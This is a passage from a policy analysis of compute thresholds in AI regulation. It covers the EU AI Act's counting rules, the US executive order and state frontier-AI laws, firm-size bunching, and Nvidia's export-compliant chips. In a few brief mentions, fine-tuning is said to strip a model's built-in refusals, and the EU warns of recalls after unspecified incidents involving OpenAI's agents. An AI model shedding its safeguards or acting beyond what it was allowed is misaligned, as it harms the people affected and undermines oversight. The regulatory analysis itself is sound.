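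For the higher threshold, the Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. Heim and Koessler, who would count only pre-training, argued that scaling laws describe that stage alone, and that developers, often several different ones, may fine-tune the same model many times, so regulators would have to keep measuring again. The Commission chose the wider count. Its general rule is that providers include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it then makes a number of exceptions:

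| Providers count | Providers need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the provider's own fine-tuning | Evaluations and adversarial testing |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples they discard | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the existing models whose weights they merge or build on | Training a stronger model from which they distil |
| Any other computation that directly updates the parameters | Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs |
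| | Research experiments that only teach the staff something |

As the row on merging shows, the EU counts the compute of the components toward the total for Ball's merged models, so merging does not hide that compute.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. The Commission set a relative limit because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. It expected few companies to cross the limit at first.

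Read literally, the guidelines leave a gap near the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the first company never crossed the threshold, and the second used only 22 percent of the original compute, so the indicator doesn't make it a provider. The guidelines are not binding and leave room for judgement in individual cases, so the Commission could probably still act, but neither company's calculations would lead it to notify the Commission.

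### What a training total leaves out

A training total measures the computation used to train a model. Several other things also make a model more capable or more dangerous, and the counting rules cover some of them.

The threshold's largest omission is inference compute, the operations a model performs when somebody uses it. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it writes out a long chain of reasoning, or makes many attempts and keeps the best one. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute usually makes up for a roughly hundredfold cut in training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, could match one trained with 10^26. They caution that the experiments behind their figures were not designed to measure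 such savings.

This trade is expensive for a company that answers millions of questions a day, because it pays the extra cost on each one. It might be cheap for someone who needs a few good answers to a dangerous question. It also threatens supervision of the largest companies less, because they can use more inference on top of large training runs.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) describes the Act as silent on inference, which is nearly right, although the guidelines count inference that produces private training data. Ansari also writes that recent developments have made "training compute determines capability" false at the frontier. But defenders of the threshold need only a correlation between training compute and capability, and long reasoning chains could weaken that correlation considerably without eliminating it.

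Distillation is training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The provider of the smaller model may have to count the computation that produced those outputs, but it need not count the stronger model's training. The difference can be very large. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 400 billion active parameters that writes a trillion tokens of training text uses

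2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

which is 8 percent of the threshold, even if the stronger model itself took 10^26 FLOP to train. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving from reusing models, by distillation and related methods, at up to about tenfold. There is a decent argument for the Commission's choice all the same. If every distilled model carried its parent's compute, a small assistant for a telephone could fall into the systemic-risk class although it was much weaker than the parent. But the total then reveals little about how much the smaller model learned.

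Fine-tuning leaves a smaller gap when the original provider does it than when another company does, because the guidelines make the provider keep a running total of compute throughout the model's life. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning raised a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once it reached 14.4 percent of the original training compute. They recommended that American regulators count fine-tuning above 15 percent, less than half the Commission's threshold of one-third. Gains on a narrow task such as mathematics can be much larger. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's built-in refusals, as Ansari points out. This makes the model more dangerous without making it more capable, and no plausible compute limit would cover the change.

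When a developer builds on or enlarges an existing model, the total under the guidelines includes the compute used to train that model. This prevents the developer from counting one large run as two small ones. It doesn't cancel out actual reductions in compute, which Pistillo and Villalobos put at 20 to 76 percent for methods that expand a smaller model into a larger one.

The training total also doesn't reflect what a model gains from tools or from working in a group of agents. An agent is a model in a program that lets it take actions, such as searching the web or running code, and decide what to do next. Much of an agent's ability comes from that program. A thousand copies working together have the same training total as one copy working alone. The Act can deal with this only through designation. In guidance on agents, the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy or tool use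 can be decisive when it considers whether to designate the model.

Risk also depends on where a model is used, so the same model poses different risks in a homework helper and in the control room of a power grid. The Act was meant to address much of this through separate rules for high-risk AI systems, but lawmakers have postponed most of them. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the postponed rules now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, the training-compute threshold has less support from the rest of the Act than its drafters planned.

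Finally, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes narrow models, however much compute they use. The guidelines give chess, weather and physics models as examples. A model that only generates DNA sequences would probably be excluded too, whereas President Biden's order had a separate, lower threshold for biology.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows that capable models can stay below the line. Its base model, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, uses 37 billion parameters on any given token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

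6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold, and the total would have stayed below 10^25 even if the later stages of training had doubled it. DeepSeek still reported results on mathematics and coding comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest reasoning models at the time. These are the company's own figures, and comparable results on reasoning tests do not establish comparable danger. However, the reported results come close to meeting the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is based on matching the most advanced models.

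### Hooker's critique and the first-filter reply

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made many of these points in July 2024, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, so a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. She wrote that many improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they don't add to training compute, a passage quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter added that a threshold gives providers an incentive to get a model under the number whether or not it becomes less dangerous.

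Heim and Koessler accepted that Hooker had identified real difficulties, but replied that she had misjudged what a threshold is for and misdescribed the laws that use one. They saw the threshold as only a first filter, which can be crude if the evaluations that follow are good. They thought the AI Act mostly used compute in this way.

Parts of the Act support them. Providers can rebut the presumption, the Commission can designate models below the threshold, and the first duty of a provider whose model is above it is to evaluate that model. The risks the provider finds determine what it has to mitigate, and the Act does not prescribe a particular safeguard at 10^25 operations.

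Other parts fit the reply less well. Under recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, thresholds "should be strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, so by their description 10^25 does not meet the legislators' standard. Cybersecurity and incident-reporting duties also apply as soon as a provider crosses the threshold, before anybody has examined the model. Heim and Koessler accept such precautionary measures if regulators can lift them later. The Act allows this only "exceptionally", and only if the provider's evidence manifestly calls the presumption into question.

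The reply is weakest for models the filter misses. When a doctor uses a cheap test to decide who needs an expensive one, patients who wrongly pass the first never get the second. Under the Act, the Commission can still designate a model the filter misses, but only if it learns about the model some other way. It can request technical documentation from most providers of models below 10^25 operations. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt, although anyone can download and test those models. Hooker's objection therefore still applies to capable models below the threshold, though Heim and Koessler are right that the threshold was never meant to determine how dangerous a model is.

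### Raising the number or holding it

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons. It sets no timetable and does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

Gains in algorithmic efficiency are a reason to lower the threshold (a later section covers how fast they come). But the same gains, together with cheaper chips, bring smaller companies over it, and supervising them costs both the companies and the regulator money. Heim and Koessler count that as a reason to raise the threshold. They would also raise it if experience showed that models just above it pose little risk, and they would take account of how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks.

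Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. Holding or lowering it makes sense if it marks a level at which models become dangerous, but it has to rise with the leading models if it is meant to pick them out. The Commission's statements favour the second purpose. In 2024 it said it might update the threshold so that it "continues to single out the most advanced models", and according to the guidelines, high-impact capabilities do not refer to a fixed level.

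This makes a model's systemic risk depend on how it compares with other models. But a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2025 can still do so in 2028, when a dozen better models exist. One can defend the relative standard by arguing that defenders will have the better models by then and institutions will have adapted. That may happen for some threats, such as software vulnerabilities, which companies can patch, but it's harder to see why it would happen for all of them.

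The number of models above the threshold is rising quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos, using Epoch AI's database, found around 20 models above 10^25 at the end of December 2024. Epoch AI counted more than 30 by June 2025, in *Over 30 AI Models Have Been Trained at the Scale of GPT-4*. Some of the increase may come from better estimates of older models, since many companies don't publish their compute.

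Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models different thresholds would capture by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Models captured (90 percent interval) |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 in total |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 in total |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 a year (median forecasts) |

The early counts fit this forecast but are only a weak test of it. If developers kept adding about 20 models a year, the total would reach about 100 by the end of 2028, the bottom of the forecast range for 10^25. Kumar and Manning, however, expect the yearly additions to grow.

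On these figures, raising the threshold tenfold would cut the number of models above it by roughly half. The reduction would be temporary, because if training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, the largest runs will grow tenfold in about 20 months. A threshold tied to the largest run would keep the workload steady, much as the proposal to link export limits to the world's 500 fastest computers would have kept that limit up to date. But a company's duties would then depend on what its competitors had trained, and the company would lose some of the advance notice that makes compute attractive as a measure.

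Keeping the threshold at 10^25 operations may be less burdensome than the number of models suggests. One to three hundred models is a manageable number to keep on file, especially since many are successive versions from the same companies. Evaluating them all thoroughly would be a lot of work, which is an argument for keeping the threshold where it is and making the duties lighter for models just above it.

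The guidelines already allow something like an increase in the threshold without any amendment. When a provider contests its model's classification, the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. As the most advanced models improve, more models just above the threshold should be able to win exemptions. The provider of a model that was among the best in 2025 could then remain bound by duties that the provider of an equally capable model released in 2028 may escape. This is because Article 52 provides for later reassessment only of designated models.

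The Commission had not changed the figure by 27 July 2026. The consolidated text of that date, which includes the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, still has 10^25. The EU appears to have kept the figure by default.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house scientific service, has also worked on other criteria. It organized the pool of experts that advised on the 2025 guidelines and published an outside study, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues' *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025). Reach is a sensible candidate because the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions it and a training total does not measure it. Heim and Koessler also suggested combining compute with the number of users. However, officials can count users only after release, so reach could supplement the early warning that compute gives but not replace it.

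### The first uses of the enforcement powers

Providers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025, while models already on the market at that date have until August 2027. The Commission could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice". If that fails, it can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards, impose fines, or have a provider restrict or withdraw a model.

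The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and went to companies that the Commission did not name. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues.

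In October, the Arabic-language news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (Arab48, 2026) said the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about safety and security. Mondaq's account is more specific and probably more reliable on this point. If it is right, most of the first enforcement round concerned duties that apply to all general-purpose models, for which the relevant number is 10^23 operations. The requests are not findings that anyone broke the law.

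Outsiders cannot easily tell which models the Commission has recorded as above 10^25 operations. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but it does not appear to have published one by the autumn of 2026. The AI Office has said only that it receives information from providers and that most of the relevant providers have signed its voluntary code of practice. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

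The Commission gave its sharpest public warning so far on 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that providers should get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall them. He was answering a question about what agents had done in use, which no provider could have reported to the Commission as a number of training operations.

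## American frontier-developer laws that combine compute with revenue

American lawmakers set their training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed it at the time. The three states with laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, also set a threshold for the developer's annual revenue. A company has the full set of duties only if it exceeds both thresholds.

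### Executive Order 14110

The order (Federal Register 2023) directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on models above the threshold. Companies had to describe current and planned training runs, say who held the model weights (the trained parameters) and how they were protected, and share the results of red-team (adversarial) tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, these results had to cover biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, among other things. The threshold determined which models companies had to report on, and these provisions did not forbid anyone to train or release a model.

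The order counted "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer could not escape by switching to integer arithmetic. It also required reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would need

10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds

or about twelve days at full rated speed, to train a model that reached the threshold. The cluster test counted only machines in a single data centre, however, so a company with two half-sized sites was below it, much as clusters had escaped the MTOPS limits.

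Both figures were to apply only until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions, which it then had to update regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the federal procedure for revising the number, but the states kept the number.

### The threshold for biological models

The order set the threshold at 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. It did not explain the figure, but a lower threshold suits narrow models because they can become dangerous with relatively little compute. The cluster described above could perform 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes.

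Evo 2, a DNA model that the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, shows what the lower threshold would have caught. The larger version has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. By the formula from the first section:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is more than twenty times the biological threshold but about 2 percent of the general one. The smaller version, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion nucleotides, comes to 1.0 × 10^23. That is so close to the biological threshold that rounding the parameter count could decide whether the model exceeds it.

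To make misuse harder, the developers trained the model without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. That precaution probably matters more for safety than the model's size, but a count of operations does not reflect it. A company reporting under the order could have explained the precaution to officials, as a filter should allow.

Trump revoked the order about a month before Evo 2 appeared. California's current law has no separate threshold for biology, and New York and Illinois use California's definition of a frontier model. Evo 2 is far below the 10^26 threshold in that definition, so none of the three state laws covers it. A model that handles only DNA would also have trouble meeting the definition's other condition, that a model be general in its outputs. The European Union would probably exclude Evo 2 as a narrow model as well.

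The word "primarily" was a weak point even while the order was in force. A model whose training data was 40 percent biological sequences fell under the general threshold, although it might have learned as much biology as a model trained only on such sequences.

### SB 1047 and the veto

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill that attached heavier duties to the same number. Developers would have had to submit safety plans, take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and be able to shut down models they controlled (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025; Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). If a developer failed in these duties and serious harm followed, the state attorney general could have sued it for damages.

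Critics complained that falling prices would bring more and more developers over 10^26 operations, so Wiener added a second condition, that the compute used for training cost at least $100 million. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the bill also covered derivative models if someone spent at least $10 million developing or modifying the original.

The cost condition was useful because a fixed dollar figure raises the effective compute threshold as computation gets cheaper, without anyone having to amend the law. Critics of the MTOPS limits wanted roughly the same effect from indexing. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same sum buys 2.8 × 10^26 two years later. However, this adjustment depends on the price of hardware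 rather than on how dangerous the models are.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The Livermore analysts had used the phrase "false sense of security" about export controls that ignored clusters. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

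Newsom's objections imply different changes to the law. If small models may be just as dangerous, the law should cover more models, as the executive order did for biology. If a large system often does harmless work, the law should impose fewer requirements on its developer. Neither objection shows that the largest models should have no special rules, and Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

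Before the veto, Wiener defended the bill by pointing out that its cost tests would spare most start-ups, West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Afterwards, he said in a post quoted by Legal Dive that companies building a powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

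Those replies address the burden on companies and the need for some law, but not the point about small models. A year later, in the findings of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may be needed then. That is a reasonable answer as long as somebody notices when such legislation is needed.

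### Three state laws

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, so his complaint about small models applies equally, but it imposes lighter duties. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

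Every frontier developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a short report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. Employees who assess these risks are protected from retaliation.

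Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments for each new frontier model. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not set standards for the framework. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

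New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began closer to SB 1047. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version that the legislature passed in 2025, which covered models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in compute, and models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. In March 2026 the legislature replaced the cost test with California's revenue test and dropped the distillation clause. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.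 The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies independent audits as the main difference from the other two states' laws. Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The act takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

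| Measure | Compute figure | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 | $100 million training cost; $10 million for modified models |
| RAISE, as passed in 2025 | 10^26 | Over $100 million training cost; over $5 million for distilled models |
| SB 53, amended RAISE and SB 315 | 10^26 | Over $500 million annual revenue for the full duties |

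Congress may override the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan discussion draft from mid-2026, the Great American AI Act, which would again use the 10^26 threshold and fully exempt developers with revenue of $50 million or less. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, most obviously the three state laws.

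### Who falls outside

The compute test excludes many capable models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold of 10^26, and the base model of DeepSeek-R1 used about a thirtieth of the threshold. The laws also exclude companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York.

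In California, a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must publish the short reports and disclose incidents, but it does not face SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which apply only to large frontier developers. Revenue is a better indicator of whether a company can afford to comply than of what it is building. A start-up that spent $2 billion of its investors' money on a very large model and had nothing to sell yet could be developing one of the most capable models in the world without having to publish a safety framework.

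Companies can also split a model's training between them, as they can under the European guidelines. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total, but it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. Read literally, the law might not cover either of two unrelated companies that together use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, if each uses less than that.

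California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend any changes to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can know in advance that they will be covered, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it, all of which are criteria of legibility. The law also aims to keep the definition up to date with the frontier, but it doesn't require the department to assess how well compute predicts danger.

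The compute used to train frontier models will probably grow a great deal. Maldonado cites Epoch AI projections of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test helps because one company may own many of those models, and a regulator that supervises companies can review a single framework covering all of a company's models.

### Regulating the company

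Dean Ball, whose 2024 criticism of compute thresholds appears in the first section, took this idea further with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They propose applying the legal duties to large AI developers as organizations, regardless of the properties of any particular model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration.

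Part of their case is that training compute is becoming harder to define. Runs often fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, and it is unclear whether the repeated work counts. If a model keeps learning while people use it, everyday use could become part of its training. And if a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, lawmakers would have to decide whether the next model, trained with that design on little compute, is covered too. States could settle these questions, but each may do so differently. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some common exclusions, such as recomputation and discarded branches of development, would let developers hide substantial parts of their work.

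Ball and Ramakrishnan's stronger argument is that some risks do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. It might also own a capable agent that knows little about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a lot about them, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. Rules about models would not address most of these risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug maker's later conduct, by contrast, rarely makes a drug that has already left the factory more dangerous.

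A company-based trigger also avoids some of the problems with small models. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics in 2024, but was almost certainly below 10^26 operations. A company-based trigger would still cover OpenAI, and the regulator could ask about all of its models. The state laws adopt this approach only in part. They use revenue to decide which companies have the full duties, but a company's framework has to cover only its models above 10^26 operations.

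Company size, however, is also a proxy. High spending suggests that a company is working at the frontier, and frontier work suggests that its models may be dangerous, but a small team's specialized model can be dangerous too. Spending is also hard to measure, because a company that makes phones, runs a search engine and trains AI models has to decide which salaries and data centres count as advanced AI research. Under the sample definition, this depends partly on whether the work aims at abilities comparable to human cognition, which an accountant cannot determine from an invoice.

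Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections of this kind. The first is that companies might split their spending among several legal entities, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat entities under common control as one, and a sham would be easy to spot with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. The second is that dangerous capabilities may spread to many smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies would then be insufficient, and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for the risks this leaves uncovered. Those risks include the small specialized models that Newsom raised, so a company threshold improves supervision of the leading developers but does not address his concern.

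### How firms respond to size thresholds

Economists have measured how firms respond when the law treats them differently above a certain size. Many French labour laws, including the requirement to set up a works council, begin to apply at 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many firms just below 50 employees and unusually few just above.

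They estimated the cost of the rules with a model in which better managers run larger firms. Firm sizes would follow a smooth curve without the threshold, but some managers who would have chosen slightly more than 50 employees stop at 49 because the profit from growing a little is smaller than the cost of complying. They estimated from the size of the bulge at 49 and the gap above it that the rules cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP given how slowly French wages adjust, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

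Some of the bulge may come from misreporting. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later compared official records and found much weaker clustering in payroll data than in the tax returns where firms state their own headcount. Some firms had apparently grown past 50 employees but reported fewer. Regulators can fix this with inspections, and it is a separate problem from firms staying small.

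Banks react to thresholds too. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and stricter ones above $50 billion, a line that Congress raised in 2018. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) used the number of banks bunched just below these lines to estimate what the rules cost. The cost was substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. This qualifies Ball's 2024 remark that banks generally want to grow despite such distortions, since some banks close to a line hold back.

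These results carry over to AI only in part. Economists can see a bulge in France because thousands of firms are near the threshold, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. The incentives also differ. For a company with $500 million in revenue, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's sales. Audits and staff will add to the cost, but a leading developer would give up far more by staying small. A company just below the revenue threshold might still delay some sales from December to January to postpone the full duties by a year.

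Developers are more likely to cluster just below the compute threshold than the revenue threshold, because they choose their training compute in advance and can avoid the full duties by staying under either one. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, a model's loss is inversely proportional to its training compute raised to the power 0.05. Cutting a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 would therefore raise the loss by about half a percent, which few customers would notice. Cutting one from 5 × 10^26 would raise it by about 8 percent, more than halving the training data would in the same fit. The leading companies have little reason to accept that increase, so the developers most likely to cluster just below 10^26 are those slightly behind them.

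## Performance limits on AI chips sold to China

Since 2022 Nvidia has twice designed chips for Chinese customers that fell just below the Commerce Department's export limits. This is visible in the product catalogue, whereas economists had to infer from bulges in the data that some French firms and American banks stay small to avoid regulation. In January 2026 the department set new limits slightly above the performance of chips that American companies were already selling.

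### Two tests in the October 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export the most capable AI chips to China, which officials would normally refuse. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The rule set two numerical limits, and a chip needed a license only if it reached both.

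The first was processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent a number. Many AI chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives about the same result for both. The limit was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones.

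The second limit capped the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Developers spread a large model over thousands of chips that constantly pass each other intermediate results, and a chip with slow links spends part of its time waiting. The limit addressed a weakness in the old MTOPS rating, exposed by clusters in the 1990s, which was that it left out connections between chips. It did not cover traffic between a chip and its working memory.

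The exporter took both figures from the highest values in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" a fast enough link, so slowing the link with software that a buyer could undo would not have exempted a chip.

Officials apparently set the limits to cover Nvidia's A100. The chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, about 4 percent above the performance limit. Its links carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the bandwidth limit.

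### The A800 and H800

By early November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower links. The H800, a version of the newer H100, followed in 2023. Nvidia's specifications for the data-centre versions compare as follows:

| Chip | 16-bit teraFLOP/s | Score (limit 4,800) | Link speed in GB/s (limit 600) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 |
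| H100 | about 990 | about 15,840 | 900 |
| H800 | about 990 | about 15,840 | 400 |

Because the rule restricted only chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could exceed one by any amount as long as it stayed below the other. The H800's processing score was more than three times the limit. Nvidia also cut the chip's 64-bit arithmetic performance to a small fraction of the H100's, which matters for simulating nuclear explosions but hardly affects language model training.

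Nvidia openly complied with the rule, and the slower links did handicap its chips. But engineers can hide much of the delay by having a chip calculate while it waits for data, so the handicap mattered less than regulators expected. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some unrestricted chips could train AI models nearly as well as restricted ones.

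### Total processing performance and performance density

The October 2023 revision dropped the link-speed test and rewrote the other one. Companies had complained that the original rule never defined an "operation", so the bureau now based the score on a single kind of calculation. Total processing performance (TPP) is

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate calculations, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the inputs. A multiply-accumulate calculation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Data sheets count it as two operations, so 2 × M is normally the speed the manufacturer advertises. For an H100:

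TPP ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The figure of 990 is for dense calculations. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high for sparse ones, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest TPP.

If the rule had used TPP alone, a manufacturer could have divided one fast chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and a buyer could have combined them in a data centre. The bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding circuits made with older, planar ones.

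An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19. Cut into four, it would become four chips with a TPP of roughly 4,000 each, but the density of each would still be about 19. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the limits were:

| TPP | Performance density | Rule for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, normally refused |
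| 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 | Notify the bureau, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 up to 4,800 | 3.2 up to 5.92 | Notify the bureau, which has 25 days to object |

The A800 and H800 now both had a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800. Someone could still divide an H100 into ten smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 1,580, and avoid every restricted category, but connecting that many chips would be slow and expensive.

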